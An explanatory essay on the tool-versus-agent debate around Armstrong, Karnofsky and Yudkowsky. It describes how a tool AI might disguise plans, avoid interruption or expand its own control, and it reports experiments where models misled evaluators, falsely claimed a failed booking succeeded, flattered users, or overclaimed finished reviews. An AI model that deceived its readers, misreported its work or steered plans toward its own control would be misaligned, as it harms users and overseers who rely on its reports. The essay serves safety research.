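# Stuart Armstrong's "Tools versus agents" and the argument that tool AI tends to become an agent

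## Karnofsky's proposal for an AI that only gives advice

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, published the short essay *Tools versus agents* on 16 May 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. It concerns a proposal to keep very capable AI safe by building a tool AI, which works out what to do and reports it to people, who then decide whether to do it. An agent AI would act on its conclusions itself. Armstrong argued that if the AI is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, a tool would be only slightly safer than an agent.

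Holden Karnofsky made the proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long post published on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, five days before Armstrong's reply. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends some of them to donors. Most of the post is about whether the Singularity Institute deserved money, and he raised the idea of a tool AI in one of his objections to its work.

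### Why GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small charity concerned with the danger that advanced AI would destroy humanity. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) had said on its blog that the Institute did not look like a strong opportunity for donors, and had promised to explain more fully later.

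Karnofsky described the Institute's reasoning as follows. Within 20 to 100 years, someone might build an artificial general intelligence, a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every way that matters. It would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and it would try to bring about the outcomes that score highest. Humans would be too weak to stop it, so everything would depend on whether the function matched what humans want. It would not match unless somebody designed it with great care, because the things humans value are a tiny part of what a machine could be set to pursue. The Institute called an AI with a suitable function a Friendly AI, and wanted to work out the theory of such functions, then either build the AI itself or give the theory to others who might.

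Karnofsky thought this plan would make a catastrophe more likely. Even if the Institute built what it believed was a Friendly AI, and a hundred leading experts had checked the formal argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster on switching it on at more than 90%. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant. He doubted the competence of the Institute, which had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009 on a budget of $541,080. He did, however, regard reducing extinction risk as a promising cause for donors.

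GiveWell as an organization endorsed the decision not to recommend the Institute, but the arguments were Karnofsky's own. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. He put the tool AI argument in the second group.

### Google Maps and the two steps

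Karnofsky's objection about tool AI starts with the example of Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can then print the route, send it to a phone, or change the settings to get a different one. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes, and that nobody needs to make it Friendly.

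He then defined tools and agents by the instructions each follows. Both first use an existing set of data D to calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, the quantity that the user cares about. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well on P.

On this account, a safe system differs from a dangerous one by a single replaceable instruction. Programmers can write "summarise" in place of "execute" wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky held that nearly all modern software allows this. His example was Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could just as easily have displayed its leading answers, with a score for each, without speaking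 any of them. He suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence works by listing possible actions and scoring them before any of them happens. If so, a tool should be the default picture of advanced AI, and anyone who expects an agent would need to justify that expectation.

Karnofsky acknowledged that some routes to advanced AI might rule out a tool, such as copying a human brain into a computer without understanding how it works. But a team that took this route could not write a Friendly utility function into the machine either. He therefore challenged the Institute to name a method that lets programmers design a utility function by hand but prevents them from replacing the instruction to act with an instruction to communicate.

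Karnofsky expected large benefits from such a tool. It could help researchers work on Friendliness, perhaps making all earlier work on the problem obsolete, and it would let them test a utility function safely before putting it into an agent. He also answered objections he had heard in conversation. One was that an AI must gather data to score its options, and that gathering data already means acting on the world. He answered that the tool treats D as fixed. If more data would help, it can report this and explain how to collect them, and people can let it skip particular reviews once experience has shown those steps to be safe. Others told him that advanced AI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that this process must end in an agent. He saw no reason why the rewriting couldn't stop after a set number of rounds and leave a better tool. Another objection was that people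 would build agents anyway in a race for power. He answered that the remedy was security against reckless builders, not a theory of Friendliness.

### The program he sketched in 2011

Karnofsky had worked out the design a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published their exchange, which opens with a transcript headed *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* and continues by email. Karnofsky's first version of the program, sent on 13 May, had two lines: predict what would follow from a hypothetical action, given the data, and print the prediction. Five days later he sent a fuller version in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. It runs like this:

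1. Read the user's request and build from it a scoring function U, which gives a number to any outcome.
2. Take an action *a* from a fixed list of possible actions S, and predict its outcome from the fixed data D. Call this prediction f(*a*, D).
3. Compute the score U(f(*a*, D)). If it beats the best score so far, record *a* as the leading action.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list runs out.
5. Report the leading action to the user.

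The loop therefore finds

A = arg max U(f(*a*, D)), taken over every *a* in S,

which is the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. If the user wants the quickest way to the airport, U gives higher numbers to earlier arrivals, S contains the possible routes, and f estimates an arrival time for each route from the maps and traffic reports in D. The score U plays the part that P plays in the definitions of 2012. To turn the program into an agent, a programmer would replace the report in the last line with a command to perform A.

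Karnofsky said the function that interprets the request would only need to be as good as a human at understanding what a speaker wants. The report would resemble the Google Maps display, breaking the action into its components and showing predictions for different times and conditions. Only the prediction function f would have to go beyond what humans and computers could already do. He expected programmers to get it by working out how humans predict things and running the same method on better hardware with more data. He then asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him.

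Tallinn's concern was the prediction function. In the phone call he had said that an AI might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to reach or check an answer. By email he asked what would prevent damaging side effects when someone asked the machine a very hard question, such as whether a given computer program will ever halt. Since the two men had agreed to discuss a system that could outdo people at every intellectual task, he complained that the prediction function was hiding all the potential problems. Karnofsky replied that any system that compares actions must be able to estimate the consequences of an action without performing it. People do this all the time, and he saw the machine's version as a formula applied to stored data.

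If the function is such a formula, Karnofsky is right that running it need not disturb anything outside the machine. But he had no method for writing one, and that is nearly all the difficulty of building the AI. His view seemed to require that the first general AI would be a tool like this, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AI. Tallinn put the chance of all three being true at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%.

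Karnofsky called the advice-giving AI enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a greedy owner than about Tallinn's warning that a trivial "master" program could turn the AI into an agent. He thought the AI would be safe if its owner meant well and accepted checks from other people.

### Why a tool would have no reason to deceive

Karnofsky trusts the tool's reports because of how its instructions are worded. The program is told to calculate which action would make P large and to describe the calculation, but not to make P large. He calls it "a category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. An agent trying to raise P may gain by misleading the people who stand in its way, but a tool gains nothing by it. The tool can still misread a question and put the wrong action at the top of its list, but that would be an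 ordinary mistake, like Google Maps picking the wrong town.

The utility function in the pseudocode ranks the predicted outcomes of possible actions during a single request. The program never ranks possible reports by what would happen after somebody read them, so the function doesn't contradict the claim that a tool has no utility function. Karnofsky granted that an observer could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, or to any behaviour, but held that no such function drives the program.

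This is also how he separated a tool from an Oracle AI, the existing name for an AI confined to answering questions. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that he thought of his own design as a form of Oracle, but by 2012 he thought the Oracles in the Institute's discussions were different. Most were, as he saw it, Unfriendly AIs with their own goals, which their makers keep in a box and try to control by force. In another version, the makers give the AI a utility function that makes it want to answer helpfully, and he thought this function would probably be as hard to write as a Friendly one. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* explained that an Oracle has a lasting utility function based on giving good advice, and so has a motive to influence things beyond the question at hand. A tool only has to report correctly which plans score highest on the measure it has been given.

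The closest public answer Karnofsky could find was *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known writer, who replied to him directly in June 2012. Yudkowsky had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals in order to decide how to think. It must plan what to learn, pick one answer from an immense number of possibilities, and improve its own code, and it cannot do these things by accident. Karnofsky found this vague and objected that it ignored the comparison with existing software. His design does answer part of the argument. The program works from fixed data, so it doesn't have to plan what to learn, and his sketch doesn't include rewriting its own code. But it still needs a powerful search for the best action. Karnofsky held that a program can do such a search without having any aim in the world, as a route planner does, and the passage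 from Yudkowsky does not show otherwise.

Karnofsky also criticized Armstrong's own work. An introduction to the Institute's views by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had cited *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on the dangers of Oracles. Karnofsky objected that the paper seemed to assume that an Oracle is an agent in a box. The journal *Minds and Machines* did not accept the paper until 24 May and published it in June, so Armstrong was defending a position that most readers had not yet seen in print.

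Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an Oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and they examine ways to control one, including physical confinement. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Oracle AI*, they also consider how an Oracle might exploit the psychological weaknesses of the people who consult it. They conclude that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Their definition does not mention goals, but they worry that a superintelligence would steer the future by "possibly flawed goals or motivation systems", so Karnofsky had some grounds for his reading.

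### What Armstrong took for granted

Armstrong quoted Karnofsky's two definitions and worked from them. He imagined an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans. It could kill all humans, or it could cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would kill everyone, while a tool would show people both plans, and they would choose the cure.

For the rest of the essay, Armstrong assumed that the AI is superintelligent and has no objectives except those people give it. The second assumption concedes a great deal to Karnofsky because it rules out secret goals such as power or survival. Any danger then has to come from the request, the plans, or the way the AI describes the plans.

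Readers were more inclined to dispute the assumption of superintelligence. One commenter in the same discussion suspected that Karnofsky had in mind a transparent and much less powerful tool, and objected that Armstrong's case relied on long chains of inference that no human operator could follow. The assumption is fair with regard to power, since Karnofsky had described a tool in 2011 that might design superweapons and cure every disease. Tallinn had suggested then that the design was either a narrow program, safe only because it fell well short of humans at something crucial such as predicting people, or an Oracle in disguise, and Karnofsky had declined to call it narrow. Karnofsky did promise that people would be able to see into the tool's reasoning, but they would see only the summary of a plan too complicated to read in full.

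## How the summary of a plan could mislead its readers

### Why people would depend on the summary

The tool in Armstrong's example offers two plans for preventing human suffering, and people choose the good one. Later in *Tools versus agents*, he says a real list would be much longer and worse. It might start with killing all humans by engineered plagues, then by nuclear weapons, then by nanobots. Next would come many ways of lobotomising everyone, then plans that kill some people, lobotomise others and cure the rest. A good plan might not appear at all. Armstrong still thinks the list would be useful because it would show programmers that the tool had misunderstood them. After a few corrections, an acceptable plan might appear near the top.

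People can reject a terrible plan only if they recognise it as terrible when they read it. Armstrong doubted that they could, because a plan consists of instructions, which rarely include their final result. The most efficient plan for killing everyone might be to implement an algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and email a certain politician, or simply to type a long series of commands. A reader could understand every step without knowing what the steps would cause. To distinguish such a plan from a plan for a cure, people would need the tool's prediction of the outcome, and the tool would also choose how to describe that prediction.

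Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise was "nearly the entirety of the problem". The tool needs a summary criterion, a standard for judging which description of a plan is better. He wanted descriptions that were reasonably accurate, left out irrelevant detail and did not seduce people into accepting the plan. He also suggested that a hypothetical human outside the universe, who could watch the future unfold, should agree with the description. Programmers would have to turn these requirements into code.

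### What a bad criterion would reward

Armstrong tried out a criterion that sounds sensible: "humans in the future would agree that the summary was good". Under this rule, the judges are people who live after the plan has taken effect, so the plan can change who they are or whether they exist. Depending on how the programmers define agreement, he thought any of these could come top:

- The tool proposes to kill all humans and calls this curing them. Nobody is left to disagree.
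- It proposes to lobotomise all humans, again under the name of a cure. The survivors cannot object.
- It proposes to turn itself into an agent that takes over the world and rewires people's minds until they agree. The summary promises a cure and a pony for everyone.

The last case, in which the program favours a plan that alters minds, requires more than a bad summary criterion. Karnofsky's 2011 program picks the plan first and reports it afterwards, so a criterion that applied only to the report could not affect which plan it picked. The program would have to rank plans and descriptions together. A false label can arise much more easily. If the leading plan would leave everyone lobotomised, the future humans would accept any description of it, so the criterion would score "cure" as highly as the truth.

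Programmers could try to avoid relying on human reactions by defining a good summary "objectively". Armstrong replied that anything they left out of the definition would be lost, such as human autonomy or the value of dealing with genuine equals. Suppose the definition covers only health, lifespan and pleasure. A plan to keep each person healthy and content in a separate room with artificial companions would get an excellent summary that never mentioned the isolation. To prevent this, the programmers would need a complete account of what people value, which they would also need to write a Friendly utility function. Karnofsky had proposed the tool partly to avoid that work.

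Leaving something out of the summary is still less dangerous than leaving it out of an agent's utility function, because people can ask questions before they act on the plan. Someone who asked whether the residents would ever meet one another might discover the isolation, but they would have to think of that question first.

Armstrong also did not think people could find the right criterion by looking at sample summaries and choosing the best. They would not know which plans the summaries described, so they could not tell an accurate summary from a merely pleasant one. They could train the tool on toy problems with known answers, but success there would not guarantee accuracy about plans that change humanity's whole future. He conceded that people could examine some of the summaries closely, which would make a tool safer than a free agent, but he called this "hardly weighty as a security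 measure".

### Yudkowsky's reply and the AIXI exchange

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, also thought the reporting step was much harder than it sounded. He called four components of Karnofsky's pseudocode "magical" because nobody had explained how to build them. The program must work out what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict the results of an action, and find a good plan without checking every possible one. He pointed out that computer scientists had needed about 30 years to produce a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, even though anyone can check a proposed solution exactly. Finally, the program must explain its plan to the user.

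Armstrong illustrated the last difficulty with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people may not even be able to verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

The natural fix is to require that the user understand the plan, perhaps by scoring each report on how well it aligns the user's beliefs with what will happen. Yudkowsky answered with an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will die soon and unavoidably, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient commits suicide, which removes the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

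The report is accurate, so a ban on false statements would not rule it out. But the example assumes that the program predicts the patient's reaction and ranks possible reports by their results. If the program instead settled on its answer first and then described it, the suicide would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky proposed a program of this kind in the comments. To make the discussion more precise, he based it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more. It uses the weighted programs to predict what would follow from each possible course of action, and then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, where the reward is a number that arrives through one of its inputs. AIXI would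 need unlimited computing power, so Karnofsky asked what developers could do with an efficient approximation. He suggested this procedure:

1. Write a program that computes AIXI's best policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, but contains no instructions for carrying it out.
2. Add a fixed routine that prints the policy in readable form, and another that answers questions about its effects. Neither routine is "driven by a utility function".
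3. Run the program and examine the output. If the policy looks destructive, adjust the program and try again.
4. Carry out an acceptable policy by other means, and repeat the process until the program has proved reliable.

If programmers could write a fixed routine for summarizing plans, its wording would not depend on the effect on the reader. The tool would then have no incentive to use Armstrong's false labels or to deliver Bur's fatal prediction.

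Yudkowsky's main objection was that AIXI cannot represent the kind of request Karnofsky had in mind. AIXI scores only its own inputs, and the programs behind its predictions might describe the world as atoms, quantum fields or "giant moving paperclips". A programmer would not know which part of such a program stood for a person. Nobody knew how to give AIXI-like systems a goal in the outside world, even one as simple as making gliders, the small moving patterns in the grid simulation Life.

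Yudkowsky also doubted that the printing routine could stay fixed. To put an alien plan into human words, a program may have to predict which statements people will understand and which they will misunderstand, and it would then be choosing statements by their consequences. He thought somebody might build a planner whose reasoning people could read without such predictions, but he expected it to be hard. He thought it was impossible with AIXI, because AIXI's plans are just sequences of output signals.

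The question-answering routine can also mislead users by leaving out an effect they care about. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that frees a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. If the program has no information that people value music, it may not mention the loss. A report of every change to every file would include the loss but would be too long for anyone to finish. This is Armstrong's point about objective criteria, and a fixed routine does not answer it, because the omission can occur even when nothing in the program favours it.

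Karnofsky replied that he had chosen AIXI for its precision, not because he thought it a promising design. He said ordinary software had repeatedly overcome both difficulties. Google Maps works from limited inputs, and he could not have made sense of its internal calculations, but it predicts journeys well and displays them on a map he can follow. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps was far simpler than a human brain. He pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to learn why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good interfaces for finding out, but neither man produced evidence about those interfaces.

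Some of Armstrong's readers shared Karnofsky's confidence. One accused Armstrong of assuming an opaque AI and ascribing intentions to it, and offered spam filters as a counterexample. People cannot interpret every number inside a filter, but programmers know why the method works and what to adjust. Another replied that almost every stronger method then in use was more opaque. The commenter who had suspected that Karnofsky meant a transparent tool suggested using weaker AIs, which people could follow, to monitor stronger ones.

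In a closing comment, Karnofsky wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about how feasible, safe and useful a tool would be. Both were making predictions about a technology whose details were largely unknown, and he saw no clear way to resolve the disagreement.

### Experiments on training with human approval

Language models have since made part of the argument testable. Developers train these models to explain their answers instead of writing a fixed routine for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. This resembles Armstrong's criterion of human agreement, although the judges are people reading the answers now, not people whom the plan has already changed.

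In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder to detect. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write computer programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained to imitate judgments of similar arguments and the other trained on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

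They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They approved outputs more often after RLHF in every case, but correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
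|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and defended its wrong answers more consistently. The second wrote tangled programs that failed the full set of tests but passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness in a control run, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flaw lay in the reward and not in reinforcement learning itself. Wen and colleagues also warned that developers who spot-check a model may miss the problem, because the same outputs can mislead them.

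A model can also learn to misreport events that its user cannot see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, the booking software returned an error, and the user saw only what the model wrote. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, and over repeated rounds of training it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

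In a therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the rest, so an average over all users would have shown little wrong. No real people took part, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. With those caveats, the booking case resembles Armstrong's false label because the reader cannot see the result and the reward depends on how much the reader likes the report.

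OpenAI met a milder form of the problem in a public product. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

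Before OpenAI launched the new model, automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Armstrong had treated spot checks as a weak safeguard, but in this case they were the only safeguard that gave any warning, though the testers had not identified the flattery. A spot check of the wording alone would not reveal that a persuasive plan ends in disaster, because the disaster, unlike flattery, is not visible in the text.

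### Reports from AI agents in 2026

More capable models still give misleading accounts of their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of documents or code and report how they had done it. The models worked as agents and opened files themselves. The researchers checked every report against the recorded actions, and counted a file as opened if the model had received even one line unique to it.

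In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose that files were left unopened. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. More capable agents did not report incomplete work more honestly.

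Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of finished work, but did not test this. They used only five scenarios, and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The percentages therefore do not apply to agents' reports in general.

The record of actions in this experiment partly serves the same purpose as Karnofsky's fixed printing routine. Ordinary software writes it without regard to how anyone will react, and it exposed the false claims. Most users, however, read the agent's report instead, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports on their own work mentioned only about one action in eleven. Even a complete record shows only what an agent has done, while the users of Karnofsky's tool would need to check a prediction about what a plan will do.

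A report could instead include the case against its own recommendation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. Readers accepted 66% of the answers when they saw only arguments in favor, and 57% when they saw arguments on both sides. Their judgments were right 58% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. Each group had 25 people, so this is at most weak evidence that two-sided reports help.

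All these experiments support Armstrong's claim that rewarding a reader's approval can produce reports that are convincing but untrue. None involved a superintelligent system or a plan for the whole world. The researchers could detect the errors because they already knew the right answers or had a record of events, but people reading a superintelligent tool's plan would have neither.

Readers are much easier to mislead without such a check. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to argue for particular answers to a series of reasoning questions, which people then discussed with it. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without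 that feedback, the figures were 38% for the assistant that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong. A driver who follows Google Maps gets this kind of feedback on every journey, but people who adopted a plan for the whole world would get it only after the plan had begun to take effect.

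## Why the best plan might give the AI more control

A misleading summary could hide the dangers of any plan, even one in which the AI played no further part. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong also argued that the search itself would favour plans that people would not resist and plans that gave the AI more to do. Scoring each plan accurately would be enough to produce this effect, even if the tool had no desire for power.

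### Plans that people would not stop

A tool that can predict the results of a plan can probably also predict how people will respond to a list of plans. Armstrong suggested that it might draft a list, predict the response, revise the list accordingly, and repeat. The only list that no longer changed might contain a single plan, so seductive that its readers felt compelled to adopt it, though he was not sure this would happen. He also saw a problem with plans that people would certainly reject. In ordinary logic, any statement beginning "if people adopt this plan" is true if they never adopt it, so a badly designed program could attach any description to such a plan.

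Armstrong's next example was a plan to kill everyone one at a time, starting with Abdul and Beatrice. An agent could begin on its own, but a tool would depend on people to carry out the steps, and they would grow suspicious after the first deaths and stop. The plan would fail, so an accurate tool would give it a low score. Armstrong concluded that the high-scoring plans would be ones that people could not stop, or would not want to stop until it was too late. Scoring plans this way removes many crude disasters from the list, but not a disaster that people would fail to notice in time.

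A superintelligent AI is among the best resources its users have, so Armstrong expected the top plans to include building another AI with suitable goals, or hacking the tool out of its restrictions. Even if programmers ruled these out, he thought most plans would work better with the AI supervising them, and that the search would favour plans that brought people back for more advice. He wrote that "its plans will have preferences" even if the AI itself has none.

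### The argument of 2014

Armstrong expanded this last point in July 2014 in *Tools want to become agents*, a short post that grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey, who was also working on the question. The argument runs as follows:

1. A user asks the tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the money, energy and influence available.
2. The best plan is the one that uses these resources most effectively.
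3. The AI is one of the resources. It is intelligent, potentially powerful, and might be able to improve itself.
4. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

This plan becomes better as the AI becomes more capable. It need not be explicit. A complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or copy the tool's software into an agent's design. It might also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which Armstrong regarded as an indirect way of making the tool an agent.

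The argument works only if the tool can represent itself as something a plan could use. Google Maps cannot, because its possible answers are all routes. Karnofsky's 2011 program takes its actions from a fixed list, so programmers could try to leave out any that expand the AI's role. This would be hard if the list were broad enough to include funding a laboratory or running a piece of code, since either action might produce an agent. The last step also assumes that giving the AI more control would improve the result, which is not true when someone asks for directions to the airport.

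Armstrong wrote that the conclusion certainly held in a toy example, and that the real question was how far it applied outside one. He kept the same reservation in *AI safety*, the slides for a talk, where he listed tool AI among the proposed solutions and put a question mark after the danger that a tool would turn into a maximiser.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had written about Oracles with Armstrong, made a broader argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, he argues that a tool may seem safe, but its internal search could discover dangerous solutions or develop agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. A solution could be dangerous even if it gave the AI no role, because a powerful search examines options that its users never considered, and the option with the highest score may achieve the stated goal in a way they would hate. The search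 process itself might also begin to pursue aims while it is still looking for an answer, and Karnofsky's replacement of "execute" with "summarise" would come too late to prevent that.

### Two ways of scoring a plan

The main objection to Armstrong came from the commenter who had distinguished tools from Oracles, who argued that a tool reports the plans that would maximise P but does not choose its report in order to maximise P. Another reader replied that this depends on how P is defined. If P includes how people respond to reading the plan, the tool is choosing its report by the report's consequences.

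Suppose a tool AI is comparing plans to eliminate a disease. People could work alone, consult the AI as they go, or put the AI in charge. The tool can describe that last plan truthfully or disguise it as something more appealing.

| Plan | Chance of success if carried out | Chance that people accept it | Acceptance × success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People work alone | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 |
| People keep consulting the AI | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
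| AI in charge, described truthfully | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| AI in charge, disguised | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |

If the tool rates plans only on their success when carried out, putting the AI in charge scores highest, at 0.95. A disguise would not raise that score, so the tool can present the plan openly and people can refuse it. If the tool multiplies success by acceptance and may use any description, the disguised plan scores highest, at 0.855. If programmers can ensure that every description is true, the same calculation puts constant consultation first, at 0.72. Similarly, one of Armstrong's readers had pointed out that a tool that took account of people's reactions might never propose killing everyone, because nobody would accept it.

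The objection therefore answers the charge of deception if the tool scores plans on success alone, but the tool would still tend to recommend a larger role for the AI. Under every rule in the example, constant consultation scores higher than people working alone. With truthful descriptions, people working alone would score higher only if the chance of their accepting constant consultation fell below about 71%. It is sensible to consult a good adviser often, and a user who sees that a plan requires it can set limits, but people who always follow the AI's advice are carrying out its decisions.

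"Success if carried out" also needs careful definition. A reader of the 2014 post argued that a single-minded tool would have no use for tricks. If someone asked for the most efficient way to cure cancer, it might openly answer that people should remove its restrictions and tell it to cure cancer. Armstrong replied with two versions of a plan to make the tool an agent and give it resources, one labelled truthfully and the other labelled as a way to give everyone a hug and a pony. The tool scores each version by its chance of success if people implement it. Somebody will object to the truthful version and stop it partway, but nobody will stop the disguised version in time. The disguised version therefore scores higher, even though the score doesn't include the chance that people will accept the plan.

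Suppose, in the invented example, that people who understood what they had started would halt the AI half the time. The truthful plan's chance of success would fall from 0.95 to 0.475, lower than if people worked alone, while the disguised plan's would stay at 0.95. Programmers could tell the tool to assume that nobody interrupts a plan, but its forecasts would then be less useful to users, who want to know what will really happen. Karnofsky's 2011 program offers better protection because it labels a plan after scoring it, so the label cannot improve the score. An action could still involve deceiving people other than the user, and the user would then depend on the report to reveal the deception.

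### Telling the tool to stop

Another reader of the 2014 post thought that a tool told to do a finite task and stop should not create an agent that pursues the task forever, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that stopping the current program does not limit what its hardware and software do later. A tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and people can then follow the plan and switch on an agent.

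The reader saw no problem, since Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another participant pointed out that Google's programmers had narrowed the range of answers themselves, and that the service had still sent drivers the wrong way down one-way streets and across airport runways. A tool that could plan anything would need a general rule limiting the side effects of its plans. One participant claimed that anyone who could write such a rule would have solved most of the Friendly AI problem. That is too strong for a request for directions, but more plausible for a request to prevent human suffering, where almost any effective plan would change a great deal.

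### Answers that make themselves true

A program can also influence people without scoring their reactions. In October 2019 the researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about how a prediction machine might come to make self-fulfilling prophecies, which come true because people hear them.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that this would not happen by default. He compared the machine with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued but realises that publishing this opinion would make investors sell. The analyst has to take an extra step to find a prediction that will still be true after publication. An ordinary learning program does not take that step, because it only looks for patterns in its data. Lukas Finnveden replied that the result depends on the training. If developers let the machine publish predictions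 and then reward it for what happens next, they will favour versions that make self-fulfilling predictions. Maxwell said this sounded like reinforcement learning, and that he had meant a program trained on existing data. Karnofsky's tool, with its fixed data D, is closer to Maxwell's design.

Vanessa Kosoy added a small mathematical example in which the program never looks for self-fulfilling predictions but makes them anyway. There are two possible outcomes, A and B. When the program predicts A, A happens 99% of the time. When it predicts B, B always happens. The program does not take its own influence into account. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and makes predictions in those proportions. If it predicts B with frequency *q*, B occurs with frequency

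*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*),

which is greater than *q* whenever *q* is below 1. A program that starts by predicting B half the time will see B in 50.5% of cases, raise its estimate, predict B more often, and eventually predict nothing else.

Demski described a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to do what it predicts. The predictions that work best as suggestions come true most often, so the machine learns to repeat them, and the person becomes more predictable. This resembles the constant consultation that Armstrong expected a tool to recommend, but it arises from repeated use rather than a plan.

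### Why Armstrong preferred Oracles

In 2012, a reader asked Armstrong whether a sufficiently powerful tool was equivalent to an agent. He said no. He saw "some daylight" between them, though much less than between an Oracle and a sovereign AI, which acts freely in the world. He expected a tool and an agent with the same task to produce different results but to be dangerous in broadly similar ways.

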